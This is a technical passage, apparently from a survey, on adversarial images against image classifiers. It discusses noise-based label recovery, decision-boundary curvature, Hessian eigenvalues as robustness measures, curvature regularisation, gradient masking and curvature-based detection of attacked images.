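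Dziedzic and Krishnan show this range, which they call the recovery window, for one ImageNet photograph. They started from a Carlini–Wagner adversarial image, added Gaussian noise at increasing strengths, and classified 100 noisy copies at each strength. With very weak noise the network kept the adversarial label. Stronger noise restored the original label, and still stronger noise produced unrelated labels. They repeated the test with stronger attacks. The window was fairly wide when the adversarial image was 0.006 from the original, and it narrowed as that distance grew until no noise level restored the label, although a person still couldn't see the change to the image.

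The gradients follow the same pattern. For 1,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images, added noise lengthened the loss gradient for the adversarial label and shortened the one for the original label. With much more noise, the predictions became random and the two gradient lengths converged. In a two-class network, these changes add little information beyond the change of label, because the more probable class always has the shorter gradient. On clean ImageNet images, noise smoothly lengthened the gradient for the correct label.

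Dziedzic and Krishnan also found that noise recovered fewer images from targeted attacks, which aim at a particular wrong class, than from untargeted ones.

#### Repeated trials

A single draw of noise may fail to restore an attacked image's correct label even when most draws would. In another experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, classified each one repeatedly with fresh uniform noise, and took the most frequent label. About 16 trials gave most of the benefit. With 128 trials at the best noise level, accuracy came within 3 percentage points of the network's overall accuracy of about 93.5%. So for nearly every image that the network originally classified correctly, the most frequent label under noise was the original one.

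### Why closeness to the boundary isn't enough

The closeness of adversarial images to the boundary explains why noise often changes their label, but not why it restores the original label most of the time.

Suppose the boundary between the original and adversarial classes is flat, and the adversarial image lies just beyond it. The original class's margin over the adversarial class is then −a, with a > 0, and noise ε changes it to −a + gᵀε, where g is now the gradient of the margin. The opposite noise, −ε, changes it to −a − gᵀε. At most one of these two margins can be positive. Since ε and −ε are equally likely, the original label returns less than half the time, however close the image is to the boundary. This holds for Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise. Other classes can't raise this probability, because the original class must still score higher than the adversarial one to be predicted.

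If the boundaries were flat, noise could therefore restore accuracy to at most about 47% on CIFAR-10 (half of 93.56%) and 38% on ImageNet, apart from a few images that the network mislabelled to begin with. The observed accuracies are far higher, at 85% and 70%.

Repeated trials increase the difference. In the two-class example, an image with a margin of −0.1 lies 0.01 beyond the boundary. Noise with s = 0.03 returns it with probability Φ(−0.33), or 37%, and a majority vote over 17 trials would lower this to 13%. If each trial succeeded 85% of the time, the same vote would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. Dziedzic and Krishnan observed an improvement with more trials, which fits the case with 85% success per trial.

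Clean images lie close to a decision boundary but keep their labels under random noise. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) tests for these two properties separately, checking stability by adding Gaussian noise and closeness to the boundary by counting the gradient steps needed to change the label. Its hypothesis is that most adversarial images lack at least one of them.

### Boundaries that bend around the wrong class

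Noise can restore a label more than half the time if the boundary bends the right way. Let T be the trace of the Hessian of the margin, taken as the original class's logit minus the adversarial class's. Noise then shifts the margin by s²T/2 on average. If this curvature is shared among many directions, the probability of recovery is approximately

Φ((s²T/2 − a) / (s‖∇m‖))

With a = 0.1, s = 0.03 and a margin gradient of length 10, T = 900 gives 85%. The average curvature across the 3,072 directions is then only 0.29. The next table compares a flat boundary with this curved one at different attack strengths.

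| Adversarial class's lead a | Boundary | s = 0.01 | s = 0.03 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | flat | 16% | 37% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.1 | curved | 29% | 85% | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | flat | 0% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 1 | curved | 0% | 2% | 60% | 100% |
| 4.6 | flat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4.6 | curved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The curved rows reproduce the recovery window. Recovery reaches one half at a noise level of √(2a/T), which is 0.015 for a lead a of 0.1, 0.047 for a lead of 1 and 0.10 for a lead of 4.6. The formula includes only two classes, so it gives the window no upper end. In a real network, noise of 0.1 also causes predictions of other classes and misclassifies many clean images. A stronger attack raises the lower end of the window until it meets the upper end.

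#### Evidence of the asymmetry

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured how boundaries bend. The curvature of the boundary in a direction v, a unit vector along the boundary, is

κ(v) = vᵀMv / ‖∇m‖

where M is the Hessian of the margin. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN, they found the nearest point on the boundary and computed its principal curvatures, the values of κ along perpendicular directions in which the boundary bends independently. Most were close to zero. The rest were positive or negative, with a bias towards the negative.

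The sign of the average curvature depends on which class's logit one subtracts. Fawzi and colleagues subtract the predicted class's logit from another class's. A negative average at a clean image then means that a random step along the boundary favours the original class. At an adversarial image just across the boundary, the predicted class's logit is subtracted from the original class's, so the average becomes positive, and random steps again favour the original class. In both cases the original class's region tends to wrap around the wrong class's, which is the shape needed for noise to restore the original prediction.

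The sign of the average curvature separated clean from perturbed images well. With LeNet, 97% of clean and 96% of perturbed images had the expected sign; with NiN, 94% and 93% did. (The table with these figures labels the signs the opposite way from the paper's text and algorithm, so the algorithm is the safer guide.) Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the same bias on ImageNet in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the 2018 conference version of the work.

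Curvature can also be used to guess the original label of an adversarial image. Computing thousands of principal curvatures for a large network is impractical, but their average equals the average of κ over random directions, which takes only a few Hessian-vector products to estimate. The method computes this average at the image for each rival class and picks the class with the highest value. On ImageNet images with very small adversarial changes, it found the correct label for 92% of images with GoogLeNet, 88% with CaffeNet and 74% with VGG-19. This is good evidence that, at least for small attacks, the margin's curvature contains the information that random noise reveals about the original label.

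GoogLeNet, CaffeNet and VGG-19 are ReLU networks, so their average curvature has to come from finite differences of gradients. Double backpropagation would give T = 0, which would lead to the wrong prediction that noise can't restore the label more than half the time.

#### Curvature in a few directions or many

The recovery formula assumes that no single direction dominates. If all of T = 900 came from one direction along the boundary, recovery at a = 0.1 and s = 0.03 would be about 66% instead of 85%, because the noise would often have only a small component in that direction and so would hardly shift the margin.

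Fawzi and colleagues collected the directions in which the decision boundary curved most at 100 training images and kept the 200 that these images had most in common. The boundary was also strongly curved along these directions at images outside the training set. LeNet misclassified many more images when noise lay within this 200-dimensional subspace than when noise of the same size lay outside it. Random noise has about a quarter of its length in the subspace, as expected from √(200/3,072), while adversarial perturbations have 0.64 of their length there for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN.

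*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) reports that steps of widely varying size along the flat directions left the class scores unchanged. It interprets the highly curved directions as the features that a network uses to recognise classes. Most of the length of a random noise vector therefore lies along directions that don't affect the scores, which helps explain why noise must be much longer than an attack to undo it.

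### Nearly flat boundaries

Ford and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that boundaries near clean images behave as if they were flat. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, they measured the noise level s at which the network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33s. For most images it was close to that, and the boundaries looked straight in two-dimensional slices through image space.

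Both findings can be true, because recovery is very sensitive to small departures from flatness. The boundary with T = 900 has an average curvature of 0.029, equivalent to a sphere of radius 34. Over the length of the noise, 1.66, it curves away from its tangent plane by 0.04, about 2.5% of that length, so it would look straight in a slice. But noise with s = 0.03 typically moves the image only 0.03 towards or away from the boundary, so a bend of 0.04 is enough to decide the label in most draws.

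The distances that Ford and colleagues compared can also be turned into a statement about recovery. Suppose that noise leaves a clean image's label correct with probability q, and that an adversarial image lies at a distance D from it. Under the same noise, the adversarial image gets the original label with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − D/s)

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, moving the centre of the noise by D lowers the probability of a region most when the region is a half-space and the shift leads out of it. With q = 0.99, noise is therefore guaranteed to restore the label of an adversarial image at the flat-boundary distance of 2.33s with a probability of at least 50%. At half that distance, the guarantee rises to 88%, so a factor-of-two error in the flat prediction is the difference between a useless noise defence and a good one. The network that departed most from the flat prediction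 was adversarially trained, and its nearest errors were further away than predicted. At that distance the guarantee falls below 50%, and noise may do less to restore labels.

The 2016 theorem requires the boundary to be much flatter than one that merely looks flat. For a single random direction, Fawzi and colleagues require the boundary's curvature times the image's distance from it to be less than about 0.2/d, and a further constant lowers the limit again. On CIFAR-10, 0.2/d is 0.000065. In the example, the adversarial image is 0.01 beyond a boundary with a curvature of 0.029, so the product is 0.00029, which is too large. The √d rule therefore needn't hold at adversarial images where noise often restores the label. Fawzi and colleagues checked the condition only with curvatures from two-dimensional slices, and found it satisfied for subspaces of about d/1,000 dimensions, which is 150 dimensions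 on ImageNet rather than one.

### Choosing what to measure

The top eigenvalue answers only one of the questions that people ask about noise.

| Question | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|
| How much can a short perturbation raise f if it takes the worst direction? | Gradient length and top eigenvalue of f |
| How much does weak noise change the loss on average? | Trace of the loss Hessian |
| How much does that change vary between draws? | Gradient length of the loss, then the Frobenius norm of its Hessian |
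| Does noise tend to favour the original label? | Margin, length of its gradient, and trace of its Hessian at the scale of the noise |
| How often does a given noise level change the label? | Labels of many noisy copies |

For a ReLU network, the trace of the loss Hessian H is the sum over classes of pₖ‖∇zₖ − ḡ‖², where ḡ is the probability-weighted average of the logit gradients. Computing it takes one backward pass per class. For other networks, one can estimate the trace by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v with independent standard normal entries, since the mean of vᵀHv is Tr(H).

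The margin's curvature at the scale of the noise can be measured without derivatives. For each noise vector ε, the margin at x is subtracted from the average of the margins at x + ε and x − ε, which cancels the gradient term exactly. The mean of this difference over many draws is the shift s²T/2, with the effect of any kinks included. In the example the shift is 0.4 at s = 0.03, and it varies between draws by about 0.01 if the curvature is evenly distributed, so a few dozen pairs are enough. A positive shift larger than the adversarial class's lead predicts recovery in most draws. If the shift varies a lot between draws, the curvature is concentrated in a few directions, and the normal approximation will overstate the recovery rate.

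The best way to find out how often noise changes one image's label is to classify noisy copies and count. With a thousand copies, a recovery rate of 85% has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, and the method needs only forward passes. The count reflects the effects of every class and every higher-order term. But it applies only to that image and noise level, and it doesn't show whether the margin, the gradient or the curvature of the boundary is responsible.

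## Comparing the robustness of models by their input curvature

The top eigenvalue describes one network at one image, so researchers usually compare networks by averaging it over a set of test images. They expect the network with the lower average to have the higher robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. A theorem and several experiments support this expectation, but it fails in other experiments. The eigenvalue's dependence on the network's confidence can explain much of this failure.

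### Bounds on the smallest fooling perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive the theorem in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They consider a two-class classifier and an image that it labels correctly. The label changes when the loss reaches a threshold, which for cross-entropy is log 2 (about 0.69), because the correct class then has a probability of one half. Let c be the loss gap, the amount by which the loss must still rise. Let g be the gradient of the loss, λ the top eigenvalue of its input Hessian and u the top eigenvector. If the second-order Taylor expansion were exact, the shortest perturbation r* that changes the label would satisfy

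(‖g‖/λ)(√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/λ)(√(1 + 2λc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The lower bound assumes the worst case for both terms of the expansion. A step of length r can raise the loss by at most r‖g‖ + ½r²λ, so the label can't change until this sum reaches c. Setting the sum equal to c and solving for r gives the bound. The upper bound is the length of a step along u that raises the loss by c, since the shortest step that changes the label can't be longer than that.

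With a gradient of length 1, a loss gap of 1 and λ = 4, the lower bound is ¼(√9 − 1), or 0.5. The table also gives the upper bound for a gradient whose component along u is 0.5, the value Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use in their illustration.

| Top eigenvalue λ | Lower bound on the distance | Upper bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.21 |

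At high curvature both bounds approach √(2c/λ), so quadrupling the eigenvalue halves the distance. The paper also gives a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2λc²/‖g‖³. In this example it equals 1 − 2λ. Because it reaches zero at λ = 0.5, this bound is useful only when the curvature is very small.

### The loss gap and the gradient must stay fixed

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state that lower curvature means greater robustness when the other parameters, the loss gap and the gradient, stay fixed. These rarely stay fixed between networks, or even between images. In a two-class ReLU network, the loss gap, the gradient and the eigenvalue all change with confidence. The next table applies the theorem to the running example, where the margin is linear and its gradient has length 10. The two bounds coincide here because the loss gradient lies along the top eigenvector.

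| Confidence | Loss gap | Length of loss gradient | Top eigenvalue | Distance from the theorem | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 1 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.6 | 0.69 |

The theorem overstates the distance to the boundary in every row, and by a factor of five in the last. It assumes that the loss has the same curvature everywhere as at the image, but the curvature rises to 25 on the way to the boundary. The lower bound is therefore not guaranteed to hold for a real network.

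The same example gives an exact relation between the eigenvalue and robustness. If m is the margin and D the distance to the boundary, the margin gradient has length m/D, and the eigenvalue is

λ = p(1 − p)m²/D²

When two networks are equally confident in a prediction and one has a quarter of the other's eigenvalue, the input is twice as far from that network's decision boundary. If their confidence differs, the network with the smaller eigenvalue can have the closer boundary. Suppose one network has a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of length 1, and another has a margin of 8 and a margin gradient of length 8. The second network's eigenvalue is about a fifth of the first's (0.021 against 0.105), but its boundary is half as far away.

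### Training that lowers curvature

The main experimental evidence for a link between input curvature and robustness dates from 2018. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN (photographed house numbers) and fine-tuned them for a few epochs on adversarial images. Before and after fine-tuning, they used finite differences of gradients to estimate all the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images. The average eigenvalues fell sharply on both data sets.

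The fine-tuning also changed how much a stronger attack gains over a weaker one. The attacks could change each CIFAR-10 pixel by up to 4/255.

| Network | Accuracy under FGSM (one step) | Accuracy under PGD (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuned on adversarial images | 61.0% | 56.9% |

When the loss is nearly linear, the gradient at the image already gives the attack a good direction, so further steps add little. On the original network, a 20-step attack lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points more than a one-step attack, but after fine-tuning the difference was only 4 points. This gap is a useful check on curvature because it can be computed without second derivatives and measures how much the loss curves at the scale of the attack.

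Curvature might still have fallen only as a side effect of adversarial training. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them any adversarial images. Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian vectors z. Estimating that average would take many products per image, so they use a single direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1. The penalty added to the loss is

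‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

The curvature penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for the strong attacks used in adversarial training. Ordinary networks were fine-tuned with this penalty for 20 epochs and tested using 20-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
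|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from near zero to within 4 to 7 percentage points of adversarial training. On SVHN, under a ten-step PGD attack with perturbations limited to 12/255, robust accuracy rose from 0.9% to 28.4%, compared with 33% for adversarial training. The estimated size of the Hessian fell steadily during fine-tuning as robust accuracy increased.

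This experiment is good evidence that penalizing curvature can make a network more robust, but weaker evidence that the eigenvalue measures robustness, because the penalty can also shorten the gradients of the margins. In a two-class ReLU network, the curvature at an image can fall only if the margin gradient shortens or the confidence changes, and a shorter margin gradient directly moves the decision boundary away from the image. The results include neither gradient lengths nor confidences, so they can't separate these effects.

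Deferred poisoning, an attack published in 2024, alters the training images so that the trained network has about the usual loss at each image but a much more sharply curved loss around it. The network's accuracy on clean images looks normal, but small perturbations fool it more easily. The attack comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions, since the loss gap barely changes and the curvature rises.

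### Adversarial loss and error rate

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, compared networks that lie along the same curve through weight space. Two separately trained networks of the same architecture can often be joined by a curve along which the clean loss stays low. They found such curves between pairs of VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10: two ordinary, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and two adversarially trained. They took nine networks along each curve, attacked the whole test set with ten-step PGD at a limit of 8/255, and computed the top eigenvalues of the input Hessian by power iteration.

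The loss on clean images had no peak between the endpoints, but the loss on adversarial images did. The average top eigenvalue had a high positive correlation with the adversarial loss for all three pairs, and the same pattern held on CIFAR-100. But the eigenvalue did not necessarily follow the error rate on either clean or adversarial images.

One network can have a much higher adversarial loss than another without making any more errors. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 at an image, and an attacker can take a step of length 0.5. If the margin gradient has length 10, the attack lowers the margin to −3 and the loss becomes 3.05. If the gradient has length 20, the margin falls to −8 and the loss becomes 8. The image is misclassified either way, but the eigenvalue at the clean image rises from 10.5 to 42. So a close fit between eigenvalue and adversarial loss doesn't show that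 the eigenvalue can rank models by robust accuracy.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a proof that the highest loss an attack can reach varies in line with the top eigenvalue. It assumes that the clean loss is the same for every network on the curve, that the second-order expansion is accurate, and that the gradient points along the top eigenvector. From the equal losses they conclude that the gradients have equal lengths, but this follows only if the losses agree in a whole neighbourhood of the image. In that case they would also agree at the adversarial image, and the adversarial loss couldn't vary along the curve. If the losses agree only at the clean image, the gradients can differ, and a longer gradient may explain part of the rise. This problem doesn't affect the measured correlation, but it means the proof doesn't explain it.

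### A table in which the ranking fails

Yao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against ranking models by the eigenvalue. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with eight different batch sizes and measured the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian at each training and test image for every batch size. They attacked every network with FGSM, changing each pixel value by at most 0.02, and saw no difference when they used ten steps instead of one.

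| Batch size | Top eigenvalue, training images | Top eigenvalue, test images | Clean test accuracy | Test accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.69 | 200.7 | 77.7% | 30.4% |
| 32 | 3.43 | 234.5 | 76.8% | 31.2% |
| 64 | 3.14 | 195.0 | 77.3% | 32.6% |
| 128 | 1.41 | 128.1 | 78.8% | 25.2% |
| 256 | 1.51 | 132.4 | 78.5% | 20.0% |
| 512 | 1.97 | 100.0 | 79.3% | 12.9% |
| 1,024 | 3.11 | 146.9 | 78.5% | 8.4% |
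| 2,048 | 5.18 | 240.2 | 77.3% | 3.8% |

The network trained with a batch size of 512 has the lowest eigenvalue on test images, less than half that of the network trained with 32, but its accuracy under attack is also less than half as high. Across the eight networks, the correlation between the test eigenvalue and accuracy under attack is about +0.18, so the eigenvalue has almost no predictive value here, and the correlation has the wrong sign. The eigenvalue is an even worse predictor for a second architecture, trained with four batch sizes. As the batch size rises from 256 to 2,048, the test eigenvalue falls from 704 to 260, and accuracy under attack falls from 38% to 16%.

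Yao and colleagues conclude that neither the input-Hessian eigenvalue nor the length of the loss gradient correlates with accuracy under attack. They suggest that networks trained with large batches may have less stable decision boundaries, so that small perturbations push inputs across them. The top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian rose as the networks became easier to fool, but they warn that this relation does not hold in general.

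The average eigenvalue depends heavily on the choice of images, as the training and test columns show. At a batch size of 16, the same network has an average eigenvalue of 2.69 on training images and 200.7 on test images, about 75 times as high. Accuracy under attack differs far less, at 48.1% on the training images and 30.4% on the test images. The network's high confidence on its training images probably explains much of the gap in eigenvalues.

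The average eigenvalue over the test set comes mostly from images near the decision boundary, which an attack would make almost any network misclassify. Whether one network withstands an attack better than another depends on images whose distance from the boundary is about the size of the attack's perturbation, and their eigenvalues may hardly affect the average.

### Multiplying the logits by a constant

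Rescaling a model's logits can change the eigenvalue by a factor of several hundred thousand without affecting the model's robustness. If a two-class network has a margin of 2 at an image and a margin gradient of length 1, multiplying every logit by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the gradient's length to 10. The boundary is still at a distance of 2, and every image keeps its predicted label.

| Factor on the logits | Confidence | Length of loss gradient | Top eigenvalue | Distance to the boundary |
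|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.0025 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.00000002 | 0.0000002 | 2 |

The eigenvalue peaks at intermediate confidence, at a factor of about 1.2 for this image, and is lower when the network is much less or much more confident. A training method can therefore lower the eigenvalue by making the network either less or more confident, without moving the decision boundary.

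The mean and median eigenvalues can also rank two equally robust networks in opposite orders. Multiplying a network's logits by 10 leaves its robustness unchanged, but it multiplies the eigenvalue at images on the decision boundary by 100 and makes the band of images that count as near the boundary ten times narrower. If the margins are spread evenly around zero, the mean eigenvalue rises about tenfold, while the median can fall almost to zero.

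### Gradient masking

Rescaled logits also interfere with attacks that use the gradient of the loss. In the last row of the table, the loss gradient has a length of 0.00000002. In single precision, the stored confidence is exactly 1 and the computed gradient is usually zero. FGSM and PGD follow the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient gives them no direction to move in and the image keeps its label, even though an adversarial image still exists at a distance of 2. A network with this problem, called gradient masking, can have both a tiny eigenvalue and a high measured accuracy under attack.

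A network trained with defensive distillation, a defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016, would have input-Hessian eigenvalues close to zero at most images. The defender trains the network with its logits divided by a constant, the temperature, and removes the division when the network is used. With a temperature of 100, the logits in use are roughly 100 times as large as an ordinary network's, which saturates the softmax. Carlini and Wagner's attacks fooled distilled networks as reliably as ordinary ones because they work on differences between logits, which don't vanish when the softmax saturates.

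Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness, so they checked their CURE networks for this gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 and then to 100 lowered the WideResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They then ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from loss values alone, without using the network's gradients. SPSA was slightly weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. On a batch of 1,000 images, SPSA and 100-step PGD reached similar margins on all but a few. If masking had produced the 41% accuracy, SPSA should have lowered accuracy much further than PGD did.

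### Normalised curvature

A robust network tends to have short gradients, and a function with short gradients tends to have a small Hessian. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, ask whether such a network is really closer to linear. They propose to divide the Hessian's largest absolute eigenvalue by the length of the gradient:

C = ‖H‖ / (‖g‖ + ε)

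Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. C measures how quickly the gradient changes relative to its own size. If the gradient and the top eigenvector point in the same direction, the Hessian term becomes as large as the gradient term after a step of length 2/C in that direction. When C is high, the network's gradient is a reliable guide only over short distances.

Srinivas and colleagues report that normalised curvature is stable between training and test images, while the ordinary Hessian norm is not. The two-class formulas suggest a reason. With the correct class as the label, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖∇m‖ and the eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖∇m‖², so without the small constant

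C = p‖∇m‖

The factor 1 − p, which makes the eigenvalue shrink toward zero when the classifier is confident, has cancelled. For a correctly classified image, p lies between one half and 1, so confidence can change C by at most a factor of two.

The batch-size table gives a rough test of this. Dividing the average test eigenvalue in Yao and colleagues by the average length of the test gradient gives between 9.1 and 10.0 for batch sizes up to 512, then 11.0 at 1,024 and 13.3 at 2,048. This ratio of averages isn't the same as the average ratio, but its correlation with accuracy under attack now has the right sign, at about −0.75. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the two largest batch sizes. Between batch sizes of 32 and 512, accuracy under attack falls from 31.2% to 12.9%, but the ratio barely changes (10.0 and 9.6).

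Dividing by the gradient doesn't solve the problem of rescaled logits. As Srinivas and colleagues intended, multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change normalised curvature, but the loss is not proportional to the logits. In the rescaling example, C is 0.055, 0.88, 2.0 and 10 for factors of 0.1, 1, 2 and 10. At a factor of 10, the network looks almost flat by the original eigenvalue, but eleven times as curved as the unscaled network by normalised curvature. The constant ε can reverse this again. If ε is 0.000001, which is about 50 times the length of the gradient at a factor of 10, C is 0.2 instead of 10.

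Two other measures don't change when the logits are rescaled, because their numerators and denominators grow by the same factor. One is the margin divided by the length of its gradient, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. The other is the curvature of the margin divided by the length of the same gradient, though for a ReLU network this curvature has to be estimated with finite differences. To compare eigenvalues of the loss, one can instead divide each network's logits by a constant that gives all the networks the same median margin on the test images. This removes a global difference in scale, but not differences between individual images.

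Srinivas and colleagues meant the normalised curvature C to separate curvature from steepness, so a low value doesn't by itself imply robustness. A linear classifier's margin has no curvature, but the classifier is easy to fool if its gradient is large. They show that a network's normalised curvature is at most a sum over its layers, where each term combines a layer's curvature with the slopes of the layers up to it. To keep this sum small, they replace ReLU with a centred softplus, ln((1 + exp(βa))/2)/β, whose normalised curvature is at most β, and penalise large values of β during training. They also hold the slopes of the linear layers at 1 and limit those of batch normalisation. The resulting networks had lower curvature than standard ones and were more robust without adversarial training, at similar accuracy on clean images.

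### Recent comparisons across models

Later work has kept the eigenvalue as a sign of robustness. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, study fast adversarial training, which makes its adversarial images in one step instead of ten. They replace the loss at the adversarial image with an upper bound. If z and z′ are the logits at the clean and the adversarial image, p the probabilities at the clean image and t the vector with a 1 for the label, the bound is

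L(z′) ≤ L(z) + (z′ − z)ᵀ(p − t) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The bound holds because the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ never has an eigenvalue above one half. Minimising the bound discourages large changes in the logits. You and Lee computed the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, for ResNet-18 networks trained by several methods with and without the bound. They found that training with the bound generally lowered the average top eigenvalue.

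The networks in each pair share the same architecture, data and limit on the training attack. Their confidence and logit scale aren't matched, and the bound could affect both because it penalises changes in the logits. Robust accuracy improved for most methods, which fits the claim that a flatter loss helps. FGSM with a random start was an exception. Adding the bound lowered its accuracy under a strong suite of attacks from 43.3% to 38.5%, and its clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. Unless its eigenvalue also departed from the general pattern, its curvature and robustness both fell.

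*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* varies the curvature of the activation function using a family of smooth activations with an adjustable sharpness α. The second derivative of softplus, one member of the family, peaks at α/4, and the second derivatives of two others derived from it peak at α/2 and α. The experiments train ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with three kinds of adversarial training.

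Robust accuracy peaked when the activation function's maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10. Below 15, the three activation functions gave nearly the same robust accuracy at the same maximum, so the peak curvature seems to matter more than the exact shape. The paper attributes the drop below 4 to a loss of expressive power, since an activation with too little curvature is close to linear. The experiments control for architecture, data and training method, but each setting had only one training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

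The paper measures the weight Hessian rather than the input Hessian, and finds it smallest in the same range. It therefore doesn't test whether the input eigenvalue ranks the networks by robustness, but its results cast doubt on the simple rule that less curvature means more robustness. GELU and SiLU have maximum second derivatives of 0.80 and 0.5, well below the best range, and the results suggest that networks with sharper activations would be more robust. Singla and colleagues found that sharper activations go with larger input eigenvalues. If both findings hold for the same networks, robustness would increase with the input eigenvalue until the activations reach the best range.

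### Curvature-trained models under standard attack suites

Researchers now usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attacks. Two use a form of PGD that sets its own step size, one on the cross-entropy loss and the other on a ratio of logit differences that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Rescaling the logits may make the PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss fail, but it shouldn't make all four fail.

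You and Lee ran AutoAttack on two methods closely related to CURE. ELLE-A penalises the loss for being nonlinear near each image, and FGSM-GA encourages the gradients at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy of it to point the same way. The table compares them with ordinary ten-step adversarial training at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
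|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ELLE-A | 82.1% | 46.4% | 43.5% |
| | FGSM-GA | 82.9% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| | Ten-step adversarial training | 81.5% | 52.3% | 48.3% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | ELLE-A | 55.2% | 29.7% | 22.9% |
| | FGSM-GA | 60.4% | 26.5% | 23.9% |
| | Ten-step adversarial training | 58.6% | 29.4% | 25.7% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack is about 3 points lower than under PGD for each of the two local-linearity methods and 4 points lower for ordinary adversarial training, so most of their robustness is real. The local-linearity methods remain 3 to 5 points behind ordinary adversarial training, but they attack each training image in one step instead of ten. On CIFAR-100, ELLE-A is slightly ahead of ordinary adversarial training under PGD but almost 3 points behind under AutoAttack. A PGD ranking of curvature-trained networks can therefore be wrong, even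 with 20 steps. The comparison by You and Lee does not include CURE, whose reported 36.3% for a ResNet-18 was measured with 20-step PGD.

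## Flagging adversarial images by curvature or response to noise

Dziedzic and Krishnan found a tenfold difference between the average eigenvalues of two groups of images, but a detector has to classify images one at a time. It computes a score for each image, such as the top eigenvalue, and flags the image if the score passes a threshold.

### From a ratio of averages to a detector

At a given threshold, a detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, and the AUC is the area under this curve. The AUC equals the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect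 separation gives 1.

A tenfold ratio of means doesn't determine the AUC. Here is an invented example:

| Top eigenvalue | Share of clean images | Share of adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 47% |
| 10 | 5% | 15% |
| 100 | 0% | 8% |

The mean eigenvalue is 1 for the clean images and 10 for the adversarial ones, but 8% of the adversarial images account for most of the adversarial mean. A detector that flags eigenvalues of 10 or more catches 23% of the adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises these rates to 70% and 50%. The AUC is 0.64, whereas it would be 1 with the same means if every clean image had an eigenvalue of 1 and every adversarial image had an eigenvalue of 10.

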